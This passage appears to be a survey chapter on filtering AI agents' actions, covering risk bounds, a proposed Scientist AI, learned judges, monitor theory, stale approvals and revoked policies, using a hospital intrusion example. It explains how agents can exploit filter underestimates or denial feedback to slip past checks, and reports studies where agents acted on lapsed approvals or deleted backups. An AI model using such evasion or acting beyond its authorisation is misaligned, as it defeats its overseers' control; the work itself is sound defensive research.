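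| Average over all lists | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than with the true list |
| Probability under the list with the largest product | Very cautious, much like the next filter |
| Highest probability in the set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Rejected almost everything, with few deaths and little reward |
| Highest probability in the set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Rarely rejected anything, with frequent deaths |

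Even the filter that used the true probabilities of harm allowed many deaths at a limit of 0.1, because 25 actions that each carry that risk give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. With $\alpha$ near 1, raising the limit increased the reward at first, but at 0.1 early deaths began to cancel the gain.

For middling values of $\alpha$, the cautious filter did about as well as plain averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. This is disappointing for the theory, because with 1,024 equally weighted lists the theorem guarantees nothing unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001, and the filter rejected almost everything when $\alpha$ was small. For larger values, the estimates were too high more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was due to the less dangerous actions. When an action's true probability of an explosion was 0.5, a filter with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated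 it.

### A "Scientist AI" as the filter

A computer can check 1,024 theories one by one, but there are too many possible theories about a hospital for anyone to write down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes training a system, called a Scientist AI, that generates theories and estimates probabilities from them. It is meant to be non-agentic, meaning it has no goals of its own, because a filter with goals could give a low estimate of the probability of harm for a harmful action that served those goals.

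To check another system's action, the Scientist AI would first generate the plausible readings of a safety rule. "Do not interrupt clinical service", for instance, might or might not forbid an action that makes records load slowly. It would then estimate the probability that the action violates at least one reading, and block the action if that probability exceeds a limit. Bengio and colleagues recommend a stricter limit when the estimate is uncertain. To build the Scientist AI, they suggest adapting existing language models in the short term and training a new system from scratch later.

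Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the idea into a formal rule. With $p_1$ for the probability of harm if the filter releases an output and $p_0$ for the probability if it withholds it, the filter withholds the output when

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\ge\theta$$

This rule limits the increase in the odds of harm, not the probability of harm itself. Suppose $\theta=\log 2$, so that the filter blocks any action that at least doubles the odds. It blocks an action that raises the probability of an outage from 0.01 to 0.02 but allows one that raises it from 0.10 to 0.18, although the hospital would probably want the opposite. The rule also assumes that withholding an action is safe, which is doubtful when an intruder is on the server. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

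Their main theorem concerns hidden goals. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would still add too much risk of harm with the filter in place:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\,R$$

To define $R$, they group the possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. They argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require a coordinated pattern of underestimates across many questions. They expect $C$ to be small too, because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Neither number can be calculated directly. A search for dangerous predictors would refute the argument if it found many, but it could not prove the argument by finding none.

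The theorem does not cover honest mistakes due to missing data, or prompt injection, both of which matter for a filter. An honest predictor that has no data on wards without a local copy could underestimate the risk of isolation as badly as a dishonest one. The separate argument for accuracy shows only that overconfident answers become rare among the questions the system gets.

These arguments have not been tested on a working Scientist AI. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to build it, released the formal case and proposals for experiments in July 2026 (LawZero, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). That month, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's immediate goal was a filter for other companies' models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its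 first working products in 2027.

### Learned judges

Developers today can use a learned judge, which is a language model or other trained program that labels each proposed action. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested several judges on agents that operate a desktop computer. The user's request was always harmless, but the agent could cause harm in carrying it out. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history. Deleting all the history completes the task but destroys records the user wanted to keep.

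In the first test, the judge saw the user's request, the current screen and one proposed action, and labelled the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. People had labelled all 324 examples using the same information. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best judge, with 79.9 per cent correct. It got every action from ordinary tasks right, but only half of the 58 actions from tasks with an added hazard like the one in the browser. People had labelled 31 of those 58 as allowed, so a program that allowed everything would have scored 53 per cent on them.

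Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then had this judge check an agent's actions during 45 complete tasks with added hazards.

| | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Stopped by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 28 | 17 | – |
| With the judge | 28 | 15 | 2 |

The judge turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. The numbers are small, and the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, a judge that was 80 per cent accurate on single actions made almost no difference to the outcome of whole tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that the hazards that mislead the agent also mislead the judge.

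Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge that screens for dangerous actions. If 5 out of 100 proposed actions are dangerous, a judge that approves all 100 is 95 per cent accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports this problem in judges that try to predict an action's consequences. Some of the seven models tested were fairly accurate overall but missed many of the risky cases. Good short-term predictions also did not always carry over to longer horizons.

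Poor prediction can also cause false alarms. *SafePred* (2026) found that weaker models often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk. *DreamGuard* (2026) instead trains a dedicated model. This model keeps a compact summary of the agent's run so far and estimates both the immediate danger of the next action and the risk that has built up over the run.

Learned judges can help in some settings. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports on 300 runs of a coding agent whose filter had learned from earlier runs that went wrong. Reviewers found that the filter prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 runs and introduced it in 7.

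### Calibration on past data

A judge's estimates are calibrated if they match how often harm occurs, so that, for example, about 5 per cent of the actions it rates at 0.05 turn out to be harmful. Calibration alone is not enough to separate harmful actions from safe ones. If 5 per cent of all proposed actions are harmful, a judge that gives every action 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but under a limit of 0.10 it never blocks anything.

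Conformal prediction can also use past data to guarantee a limit on the probability of missing a harmful action. Suppose the hospital has the judge's risk scores for 99 past actions that were harmful. It sets the filter to reject any action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of these. If the next harmful action comes from the same process as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 (ignoring ties). The action gets past the filter only if its score is among the lowest five, so the probability of a miss is 5 per cent.

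This works however bad the judge is. A bad judge gives some harmful actions very low scores, which lowers the cut-off and causes more false alarms. But the 5 per cent is an average over all harmful actions and over the past data the hospital might have collected, so the filter could catch every dangerous wipe and still miss most of the dangerous resets.

It is also not the probability that an approved action is harmful, which depends on how common harmful proposals are. Suppose the filter misses 5 per cent of harmful actions and rejects 20 per cent of safe ones. If 1 per cent of proposals are harmful, then about 0.06 per cent of the approved actions are. If an attack raises the share of harmful proposals to 20 per cent, the figure becomes

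$$\frac{0.20\times 0.05}{0.20\times 0.05+0.80\times 0.80}\approx 1.5\text{ per cent}$$

which is about 24 times as high, even though the filter still misses only one harmful action in twenty.

The guarantee fails when harmful actions start to look different from those in the old data. The hospital might move its records to a new system, so that a restart that used to be harmless now cuts off the wards. The judge would still give restarts low scores, and nothing in that data would reveal the mistake. DeAction, a judge built by other researchers for desktop agents, scored 84 per cent on the benchmark introduced with it. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's test, it scored 58 per cent and recognised only 21 per cent of the unsafe actions. Part of the drop may be due to the different labels, since the original benchmark only separated aligned from misaligned actions.

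New data would help, but the filter biases it because the hospital learns only whether approved actions caused outages, not whether rejected ones would have. A judge that wrongly rejects a whole class of safe actions can therefore keep doing so without producing any evidence of its error.

### Why the recommended action is riskier than it looks

Even if a filter's risk estimates are correct on average, they tend to be too low for the actions it approves. A high-scoring action that is too dangerous passes only if the filter underestimates its risk. The agent then picks the approved action with the highest score, which is often one the filter should have rejected.

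Suppose the agent can recommend one mild response, with a score of 0.65 and a 0.04 probability of causing an outage, or one of several drastic responses, each with a score of 0.80 and a 0.16 probability. The filter blocks any response whose estimated probability exceeds 0.10. Each estimate is equally likely to be half the true probability or one and a half times it, independently of the others. A drastic response therefore gets an estimate of 0.08, which passes, or 0.24, which doesn't, although its estimate is correct on average. The agent recommends a drastic response whenever at least one passes, because it has a higher score than the mild response, which always passes.

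| Drastic responses available | Chance that the agent recommends one | Average estimated risk of the recommendation | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.070 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.079 | 0.156 |

When the agent has five drastic responses to choose from, the filter barely reduces the risk from the 0.160 it would be without the filter. The filter's records would still look excellent, because every recommendation had an estimated risk below the limit. The problem gets worse if a more capable agent thinks of more options, or if the agent learns which descriptions of an action get low estimates.

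Calibrating the filter helps in this example, because the hospital would notice that responses rated at 0.08 cause outages 16 per cent of the time. But calibration over all candidates isn't always enough. Suppose half of the responses rated at 0.08 have a true risk of 0.02 and the other half 0.14. The rating is calibrated, yet if the riskier half has the higher scores, the agent will keep choosing from it. The hospital has to check the estimates against the outcomes of the actions the agent recommended, or use the score as an input to the estimate.

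A system can make its filter stricter as the number of candidate actions grows. If the filter estimates an upper limit for each action's risk, and each limit has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, then across 20 actions with independent errors the chance that at least one limit is wrong is 64 per cent. Allowing each limit only a 0.25 per cent chance of being wrong keeps the chance of any error to 5 per cent at most, but it widens the margins and causes more false alarms.

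A second judge can check the chosen action from scratch. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, it rejects half of the drastic responses that the first judge approved. But if the agent can propose another response after each rejection, it can keep going until one passes. With five drastic responses, the chance that at least one passes both judges is still 76 per cent. Two judges built on similar models will also probably share many of their errors.

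In principle, an agent cannot defeat the cautious bound for dependent data by searching through more actions, because the bound holds for every action at once as long as the true theory is in the set. This protection is lost when a neural network approximates the weights, since the agent can then search for actions on which the network is wrong. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems. The accuracy on most questions that the Scientist AI promises does not protect against the same search, because an agent looking for high-scoring actions that pass the check will tend to find the rare questions on which the estimated probability of harm is too low.

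## What happens after an action is rejected

After a filter rejects an action, the system must still respond, even if the agent only recommends its next-best action. Designers can handle a rejection in five main ways.

| Response | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Withhold the action silently | At least one other acceptable action |
| Withhold it and give the reason | A reason that the recipient can use and that reveals no secrets |
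| Replace it with another action | A substitute that also passes the filter |
| Send it back to the agent for revision | An agent that can revise, and a limit on the number of attempts |
| Ask a person | Somebody with the authority to decide, and time to wait for an answer |

Rejecting an action silently can work when the decision maker needs only one good option. Under the hospital's strict filter, the technician would see the credential reset and never learn that isolation had narrowly failed. But an agent that gets no explanation may propose the same action again, so the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built returns structured feedback to the agent with each denial.

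In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much the content of such feedback matters. Four small language models proposed database changes that became unsafe before taking effect, and a guard blocked them. In 1,839 such cases, where no retry was safe, the researchers varied what the model learned about the block and counted how often it tried again.

| What the model learned | Tried again |
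|---|---|
| The record's version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The record's version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A safety condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and the value that broke it | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the models the current record and telling them that a condition had failed. Naming the failed condition added 3.6 percentage points, less than the 5 points the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for a meaningful difference. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so leading models may need less help. An agent under an attacker's influence can also use a precise reason to learn what to change to get past the filter.

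The substitute for a rejected action may also be unacceptable. If the hospital's filter replaced the wipe with isolation, the highest possible probability of an outage would drop from 0.30 to 0.12, still above the limit of 0.10. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design for controlling high-risk actions, therefore treats any substitute as a new action that needs its own check.

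### What a monitor can enforce by blocking

Some rules cannot be enforced by blocking actions, however good the filter is. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it if the next step would break a policy. Because such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later, it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen.

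Let $G$ be the set of acceptable runs, where a run is a sequence of events. $G$ is a safety property if every unacceptable run $\sigma$ has a finite beginning that no continuation $\tau$ can put right:

$$\sigma\notin G\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\ \forall\tau:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau\notin G$$

Here $\sigma_{\le i}$ stands for the first $i$ events of the run. Schneider describes the monitors as security automata. A security automaton moves between states as events arrive, and stops the program if it has no move for the next event. For example, an automaton that forbids sending messages after reading a file needs two states. It starts in one that has a move for every event, and reading a file takes it to the other, which has no move for sending. The true-or-false value that tracks the hospital's backups works in the same way, with no move for a wipe while the value is false.

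Suppose the hospital adds a rule that after any wipe, somebody must eventually tell the duty manager. The agent wipes a server at 02:00, and by 03:00 nobody has told the manager. The rule is still not broken, because the agent could send the message at 03:01. The same is true an hour or a week later, so the monitor can never establish a violation and block something. The monitor could refuse the wipe itself, but that would also stop an agent that was going to tell the manager.

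The monitor could enforce a stricter rule that forbids the agent to do anything after a wipe except tell the manager. Schneider discusses the same idea for a seller who has taken a customer's money. The monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Likewise, the hospital's agent could stop after the wipe without telling the manager. If the messaging system were down, the stricter rule would also prevent the agent from restoring the patient records.

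A monitor that can only block actions can't ensure that the manager is informed, even if the policy sets a deadline. "Within ten minutes" is a safety property, because no later event can repair a missed deadline, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. If the limit is instead ten further actions, the monitor can enforce it by blocking the eleventh, but this still leaves the manager uninformed.

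### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that monitors with more powers can enforce more rules. Their edit automata can suppress an action the program attempts and insert one it did not attempt. They must be sound, meaning the resulting run always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning a run that already obeys the policy comes out unchanged. Without transparency, a monitor could satisfy most rules by blocking everything.

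In theory, an edit automaton can enforce the rule about the duty manager. When the agent orders a wipe, the monitor holds the order back but reports that the wipe succeeded. If the agent later sends the message, the monitor releases the wipe and the message together. If the agent never sends it, the wipe never happens, so there is nothing to report.

A monitor that holds back actions until the run satisfies the property can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. For example, if the agent reports every wipe before ordering the next one, the run keeps returning to a point where no report is outstanding, and the monitor can then release the actions it has held back.

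Overlapping duties can prevent the monitor from ever releasing the actions. Suppose staff must eventually reconnect every server they isolate. They isolate server 1 and then server 2, reconnect server 1, isolate server 3, reconnect server 2, and so on. Every server comes back, but at least one is always offline, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release the actions.

The method also assumes that the monitor can simulate an action while holding it back. Ligatti and colleagues point out that the monitor can't do this for an email if the program needs the reply, and that delaying an action may change its effect. If the monitor delayed an isolation by an hour, the intruder would stay connected for that hour.

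Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to language-model agents whose actions are irreversible. A filter that must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect can enforce only safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it cannot recall a payment, and blocking one would interfere with an agent that was about to confirm it. Replacing actions may let an agent do more useful work, but it does not make any more rules enforceable. Ray suggests that asking a person could be analysed similarly but proves no result about it.

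The practical way to notify the duty manager is to have the monitor send the message itself immediately after the wipe. This is not strictly transparent, because the manager gets two messages if the agent was already going to send one, but the hospital would probably not mind.

*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) calls an event observable if the system reports it to the monitor, suppressable if the monitor can prevent it, and causable if the monitor can make it happen. The intruder's actions are at best observable. The agent's wipe is suppressable if the agent has to ask before wiping, and the message to the manager is causable if the monitor has its own access to the messaging system. With that access, the monitor can meet the ten-minute deadline, although it cannot make the manager read the message.

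### When every option fails

Suppose the hospital lowers its limit on the probability of an outage from 0.10 to 0.02 and still compares the limit with the upper end of each interval. The upper ends are 0.30 for the wipe, 0.12 for isolation, 0.03 for the credential reset and 0.20 for watching, so the filter rejects every response, including doing nothing. If the technician then waits, the hospital is in effect watching, and the probability of an outage could be as high as 0.20.

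The theory of monitors excludes this case by assumption. Ligatti and colleagues require that doing nothing satisfy the policy, because no monitor can enforce a rule that every possible run breaks. Ray's filter can always block safely because blocking has no outside effect in the model. On the hospital's server, however, blocking may not be safe, because the intruder can act while the agent waits.

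In their 1997 report on catastrophic risk, Ekenberg and colleagues recognise that sometimes all strategies are undesirable "but we nevertheless have to choose". They give no procedure for choosing, but several are possible.

A fixed fallback is fast, and the hospital can test it in advance, but somebody has to choose it before knowing the circumstances. Doing nothing would be a tempting but poor default here, because only the wipe has a worse possible outcome. The credential reset would be a better fallback, unless nobody with permission to reset credentials is on duty.

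The hospital could instead relax its constraints in a stated order. If the limit first rises from 0.02 to 0.05, only the reset passes. If it first rises to 0.12, isolation also passes, and the agent recommends isolation because it scores higher. The recommendation also depends on which part of a constraint is relaxed. If the reset is unavailable, the agent recommends isolation when the limit is raised to 0.12, but watching when the limit stays at 0.02 and is compared with the lower ends. An institution can at least debate the order in advance and defend it afterwards, which is harder with a choice made during an attack.

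Choosing the action with the smallest violation requires no list of steps. The reset exceeds the limit by 0.01, isolation by 0.10, watching by 0.18 and the wipe by 0.28, so the agent recommends the reset. This method ignores the scores, so the agent would pass over a far more useful action that was only slightly riskier.

Measuring the violation becomes harder when the constraint has two thresholds. Ekenberg and colleagues note that people may prefer a strategy with a worse possible outcome if that outcome is much less probable. For example, suppose a constraint rejects any action with an outcome worth less than 0.10 that has a probability above 0.03. One action has an outcome worth 0.02 with probability 0.04, and another has an outcome worth 0.06 with probability 0.20. One can multiply each shortfall in value by its probability:

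$$(0.10-0.02)\times 0.04=0.0032,\qquad (0.10-0.06)\times 0.20=0.0080$$

The first action has the smaller violation by this measure. But the calculation is an expected loss, so it needs exact severity figures, which the constraint was meant to make unnecessary.

The last possibility is to hand the case to a person, who may know things that are missing from the model. The technician may have no authority to exceed the hospital's limit, so the case would go to the duty manager. Until the manager answers, the hospital is watching by default. Asking a person therefore requires an interim action and a deadline, after which a fallback applies. The hospital could reset the credentials at once and ask the manager whether to isolate the server as well, because the reset has the smallest violation and leaves the other responses open.

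### Approvals that go out of date

Suppose the manager approves a wipe at 02:10, relying on a backup from 02:00. A nurse saves a record at 02:15, and the agent wipes the server at 02:20. The approval was sensible at the time, but the record is lost because the backup predates it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorization decay. Repeated requests for approval tire people and encourage broad "remember my approval" permissions if they come too often, but asking too rarely lets agents act on old approvals.

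Comparing versions of the server's data, as in the backup rule for Agent-C, would detect the nurse's record but not a manager's change of mind at 02:15 that left the data the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines this case. Santos-Grueiro also analysed 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other 5, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it changed, for example after a script was rewritten.

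Santos-Grueiro proposes that when an action takes effect, the system carrying it out must have one complete, current justification for exactly that action. Checking the parts of that justification separately is not enough. Suppose somebody gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for that version and then withdraws it. Approval 3 is still in force, and approval 4 is for the current version. A system that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version would allow the action, although no live approval covers version 8.

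In tests with five language models, the agents' instructions stated the rule about approvals. When an approval lapsed without notice, all five models usually completed the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

Santos-Grueiro also had the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models fix software bugs and publish the result. A check on the software's version alone let through all 12 publications whose approval had been withdrawn, while the full check let through none. When approval was withdrawn without notice and the full check refused publication, the agent published to a test environment instead in 11 of 12 cases. It had separate permission to do this, and its instructions named the test environment as the fallback.

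In Wu and colleagues' design, each approval covers one exact action, works once, and expires at a set time. They ran 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval, and exactly one attempt succeeded each time. In another 100 trials, they withdrew an approval while a program was trying to use it, and nothing took effect after the withdrawal. These tests used a small simulation of bank transfers, so they are weak evidence of how the design would work in a hospital with many separate systems.

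In Wu and colleagues' design, any new version of the policy also cancels existing approvals, even if the new version still permits the approved action. This is safe but causes false alarms. To measure how many false alarms such caution can cause, Zheng and colleagues took 16 operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and changed the database just before each one took effect. Some changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless. The table gives results for three guards on the same scripted operations.

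| The guard blocks the operation if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Share of all operations completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The operation's safety conditions no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three guards allowed an unsafe operation in these tests, whereas 45.5 per cent of operations were unsafe with no guard. The guard that rechecks safety conditions covers only those that somebody has written down, though it otherwise looks clearly best. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the written conditions did not cover, this guard let all five through. The two cruder guards stopped three of them, including an approval that expired at the last moment, because these hazards changed the record itself. They missed the other two, including a new job that needed the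 file the agent was about to delete, because those changes were stored elsewhere.

The check also has to be part of the operation. When a separate service checked the authorisation just before the database change, and researchers timed revocations to fall between the two, 9.1 per cent of operations were unsafe. When changes came at random times, at most 0.5 per cent were unsafe. But the gap between check and change usually lasted less than a millisecond in these tests, and when a person has to approve the action, the gap can last many minutes.

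The hospital should recheck both the backup and the manager's approval as part of the wipe. If a nurse has only opened a record to read it, the backup is still good and nobody needs to wake the manager again.

### Revoked policies that agents still follow

Policies go out of date too. Many agents keep facts and rules in long-term memory, where an update often marks the old rule as revoked without deleting it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five such memory systems. They stored a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and had a language model choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The test covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each combination.

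Two of the systems returned both policies, one by default and the other only after the researchers changed a setting. Both systems ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario. The agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1 per cent). Shen and colleagues suggest that old policies rank higher because their wording is more absolute, which suits similarity search.

Telling the model to ignore superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37.2 per cent, because the text did not show which policy was superseded. A filter on the chosen action reduced it to 18.1 per cent, even though the researchers gave the filter the text of the revoked policies. Removing revoked policies before the model read them reduced it to zero.

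One scenario is close to the hospital's situation. The revoked policy told staff to delete all backups if they suspected a breach. The agent's instructions forbade this without written approval from the head of information security, yet agents chose to delete the backups in 46.1 per cent of trials. In the other four scenarios with an explicit prohibition, the average was 4.6 per cent. The backup prohibition was the only one with an exception, and the revoked policy also said it took precedence, so it is unclear from the test which of these misled the agents.

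Removing revoked policies works only if the memory has recorded the revocation. Shen and colleagues supplied the policies as plain text that said one replaced the other. One system recorded the revocation in 6 of the 9 scenarios, another in 4, and the other three in none. The system that recorded 6 did not show applications which policies it had marked as revoked, so they could not filter them out.

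Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that also looks for contradictions between policies and withholds the older one. The guard reduced unsafe choices only from 364 to 315 out of 810 on the system that hid its marks, and on several systems it sometimes withheld current policies. An early version guessed which policy was older from the order of the search results. In one setting it kept the revoked policy and withheld the current one, which raised the rate of unsafe choices from 0 to 100 per cent. When the later version cannot tell which policy is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

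A filter that looked up its rules in such a memory could make the same mistake as the agent and approve the deletion of the backups. The hospital would do better to keep the filter's rules in a separate store that returns only the current version.

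## How people decide when some options are withheld

The hospital's adviser could show the technician all four responses and recommend one, but the technician could ignore the recommendation, as many pilots ignore collision warnings. The adviser could instead use an option set, in which it offers only the responses that pass the filter and requires the technician to choose one of them.

Advice works well only if people can tell when it is better than their own judgement. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, note that despite a lot of research, nobody knows how to guarantee that they can. When the software limits people to a set of options, they don't have to decide whether to trust it, because they can't choose anything it has excluded. The drawback is that the software may exclude the best option.

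### Letting people choose outside the set

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested option sets on 2,751 people recruited online, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 blurred pictures. Each picture showed one of 16 kinds of object, such as a chair or a bear. A trained classifier scored all 16 possible answers for each picture, and the software listed those above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction, which let them control how often the list contained the right answer.

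In the strict version, participants had to pick an answer from the list. In the lenient version, they could also choose "Other" and name anything else. People working without a list were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8 per cent of the time. Letting people choose "Other" made them less accurate at every competitive threshold, even though it was the only way to be right when the list omitted the correct answer.

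To explain this, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared two counts from the lenient version. People sometimes found the right answer when it was missing from the list, but less often than they missed it when it was there. This explanation is incomplete because the second count includes people who chose a wrong answer from the list, which the strict version also allows. Counting only people who chose an answer outside a list that contained the right one would be more informative. The participants were also naming everyday objects, and a specialist may be better at judging when a list lacks the right answer.

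### The wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended option sets to tasks in which each action affects the next choice. In its experiment, 1,600 people each played ten games in which they tried to save a forest from a fire.

The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out the fire on one burning tile. Each of the other burning tiles may set fire to its healthy neighbours, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 that depends on how many trees the neighbour has. A tile burns out by itself after three steps. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire ends.

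An AI agent that had trained on 150,000 simulated games scored every available action. The software rescaled these scores to between 0 and 1. With $\tilde q(a)$ for the rescaled score of action $a$ and $a_{(1)}$ for the action with the highest score, the player could choose $a_{(1)}$ or any action for which

$$\tilde q(a)+W\ge\tilde q(a_{(1)})-\varepsilon$$

Here $W$ is a small random bonus, usually below 0.02, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the option set. The player can choose any burning tile at $\varepsilon=1$, but usually only the AI's top-ranked tile at $\varepsilon=0$. Excluded tiles appeared faded, and the player couldn't select them.

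To find the best $\varepsilon$, one has to try different values on people. The random bonus makes this easier because it prevents the average result from jumping when $\varepsilon$ changes slightly, so a result at one value is informative about nearby values. The search then works as follows:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and have people play some games at the midpoint of each.
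2. Discard any interval whose average result is too far below the best one.
3. Cut the remaining intervals in half and repeat, with more games at each midpoint.

An interval of length $l$ survives if its average is within $(2+L/2)\,l$ of the best, where $L$ is a limit on how steeply the average result can change with $\varepsilon$. Straitouri and colleagues prove that such a limit exists, but their proof gives a figure above a million for this game. They used 150 instead when they tested the search on the recorded games. The search found the best value and needed fewer games than one that spread the games evenly over the range.

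Players did best with $\varepsilon$ at around 0.1, when their average reward was 29.65 per cent higher than that of people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31 per cent higher than the AI agent's when it played alone. The reward was a negative count of the tiles that caught fire, with later tiles counting slightly less, so the first figure means that about 30 per cent fewer tiles caught fire.

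Most of this gain came from the AI. By the same figures, letting it play alone would have reduced the losses by about 28 per cent. The players added a small extra gain, and since they saw the same map as the AI, they must have corrected some of its mistakes. However, the researchers appear to have picked the best range of $\varepsilon$ from the same games in which they measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate it.

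The result applies only in part to a security filter, because Straitouri and colleagues built their sets for performance. Their rule excludes low-scoring actions, whereas a security constraint often excludes a high-scoring one. The hospital's four responses have rescaled scores of 1 for the wipe, 0.89 for isolation, 0.56 for the credential reset and 0 for watching. With $\varepsilon=0.15$, the rule would let the technician choose only the wipe or isolation, even though only the reset passes the hospital's strict filter.

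So the game is evidence that people can do well with a restricted list, at least when it contains the options a good adviser ranks highest, but not that they do better when a filter removes those options for safety. Straitouri and colleagues say their method would have to account for safety before anyone used it in high-stakes settings.

### Counterfactual harm

Removing an attractive option can make people more accurate on average while making some of them wrong. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, give an example with three possible answers, whose probabilities of being right are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When the first is right, the person picks among all three at random. When the second or third is right, the person picks it with probability 0.60 and otherwise picks the first. With all three on the list, the person is right with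 probability

$$0.40\times\tfrac13+0.60\times 0.60\approx 0.49$$

If the software removes the first answer, the person no longer confuses it with the others and is right whenever the second or third answer is correct, which happens with probability 0.60. The best list therefore leaves out the most likely answer, so no method that only takes answers from the top of a ranking would find this list.

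But with probability $0.40\times\tfrac13\approx 0.13$, the first answer is correct and the person would have picked it from the full list. The shorter list then causes counterfactual harm, meaning that someone who would have chosen correctly alone chooses wrongly because of the system.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define it formally. Let $y$ be the right answer, $\hat y$ the person's choice without the system, and $\hat Y_C$ the choice that the same person would have made from the set $C$. With $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, the harm is

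$$h=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ \mathbb{1}[\hat y=y]-\mathbb{1}[\hat Y_C=y]\}\big]$$

where the average is over what this person might have chosen from the set. If the person was wrong without the system, $h$ is zero, because the system could not have made the choice worse.

Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without a system that shortens the list of options. The researchers therefore assume that a shorter list never causes a person who would have been right to go wrong, as long as the right answer stays on it. Under this assumption, the system does harm only when the person would have been right without it and its list omits the right answer. The researchers can then estimate the harm before anyone uses the system, from decisions that people made without it.

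To limit the average harm to $\alpha$, one takes $n$ such decisions and counts those in which the person was right but the system would have withheld the right answer. The threshold for the list then has to be loose enough that

$$\frac{\text{harmed}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

For example, with 99 past decisions and a limit of 5 per cent, the system may harm at most four of them. The guarantee holds on average for new decisions from the same source.

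An experiment can't test the assumption, because the assumption is about what the same person would have done under two conditions. It can test a weaker version, that people are on average at least as likely to be right with a shorter list that still contains the right answer. The earlier study found this pattern for all but the easiest pictures. But the weaker version gives only a range for the harm. Suppose that in 3 per cent of all cases people were right and the list would have lacked the answer, and in 20 per cent they were wrong and the list would have contained it. The average harm could then be anywhere from 3 to 23 per cent, because a shorter list might help some of those who were wrong while misleading others who were right.

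On the picture-naming task, Straitouri and colleagues found that every system that shortened the list of options did some harm. The thresholds that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1 per cent. A designer therefore has to give up some accuracy to protect the people who would have answered correctly on their own.

The hospital could apply the same method to its own filter by replaying past incidents and loosening the limit on the probability of an outage until the filter blocks few enough good decisions. But the limit on outages can conflict with the limit on blocked good decisions. If the filter blocks 8 per cent of good decisions when the outage limit is 0.10, and blocks only 5 per cent once the limit is raised to 0.15, the hospital cannot have both an outage limit of 0.10 and a 5 per cent cap on blocked good decisions.

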